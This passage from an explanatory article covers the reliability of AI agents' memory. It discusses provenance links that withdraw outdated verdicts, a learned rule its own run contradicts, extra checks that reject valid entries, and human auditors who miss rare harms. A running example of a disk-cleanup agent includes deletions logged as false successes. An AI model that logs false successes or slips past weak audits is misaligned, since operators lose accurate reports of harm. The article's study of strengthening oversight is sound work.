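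Tether was less effective when the information about dependencies arrived in a different conversation from the verdict. Agents then published 9% to 22% of the affected items, or 30% when a weaker model wrote the memory. Tether also withdrew about 10% of the verdicts that were still valid. The disk company could similarly link "files older than 90 days are safe to delete" to the version of the record-keeping policy that justified it, so that the verdict would be reviewed if the policy changed.

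Links to sources also let an agent or engineer check a lesson against what happened. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes a rule that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicts it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could do without any memory. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording which memories influenced each action, so that an engineer can re-examine those actions if a memory turns out to be wrong.

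None of this corrects entries that share a flaw but not a source. If a complaint reveals one false success among the disk agent's deletions, the company can follow links to the copies and rules that came from it, but the other 48 false successes stay labeled as successes. The company also has to raise its estimate of h for every deletion in the log, including those unrelated to the complaint.

### Checks that reject good entries and auditors who miss harms

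*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that a verifier is more likely to reject a valid memory entry when it examines the entry in more detail, because every check can be wrong. If each of ten independent checks passes a valid entry 97% of the time, only 74% of valid entries pass all ten. Since adding checks can make an agent's memory worse, a company should reserve detailed checks for actions that could do serious harm.

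Human auditors make mistakes too, and they tend to miss rare cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven missed even more, as one would expect when the typical voter is more often wrong than right.

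If the disk company's auditors missed half of the losses, a true rate of 5% would look like 2.5%, and 300 clean audits would put the rate below 2% instead of 1%. Hiring more auditors who miss the same losses wouldn't help.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants also got feedback on separate images with known answers. When 50% rather than 20% of those images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

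Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped the group, especially after the researchers adjusted the answers. They used the images with known answers to fit α and β in

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the adjusted one. They did this for each person and then for the group's average. With 20% of the feedback images cancerous, groups of nine missed about 28% of the cancerous cells when they answered yes or no, and about 9% with adjusted probabilities. False alarms were only about 3%.

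The disk company could try the same approach by mixing past deletions with known results, half of them harmful, into its auditors' work and asking the auditors how likely each deletion was to have destroyed something. The evidence for this approach comes from cell images, and engineers reading agents' logs may make different mistakes. The known cases would at least let the company measure how many losses its auditors miss, but only for kinds of loss that somebody has already discovered.
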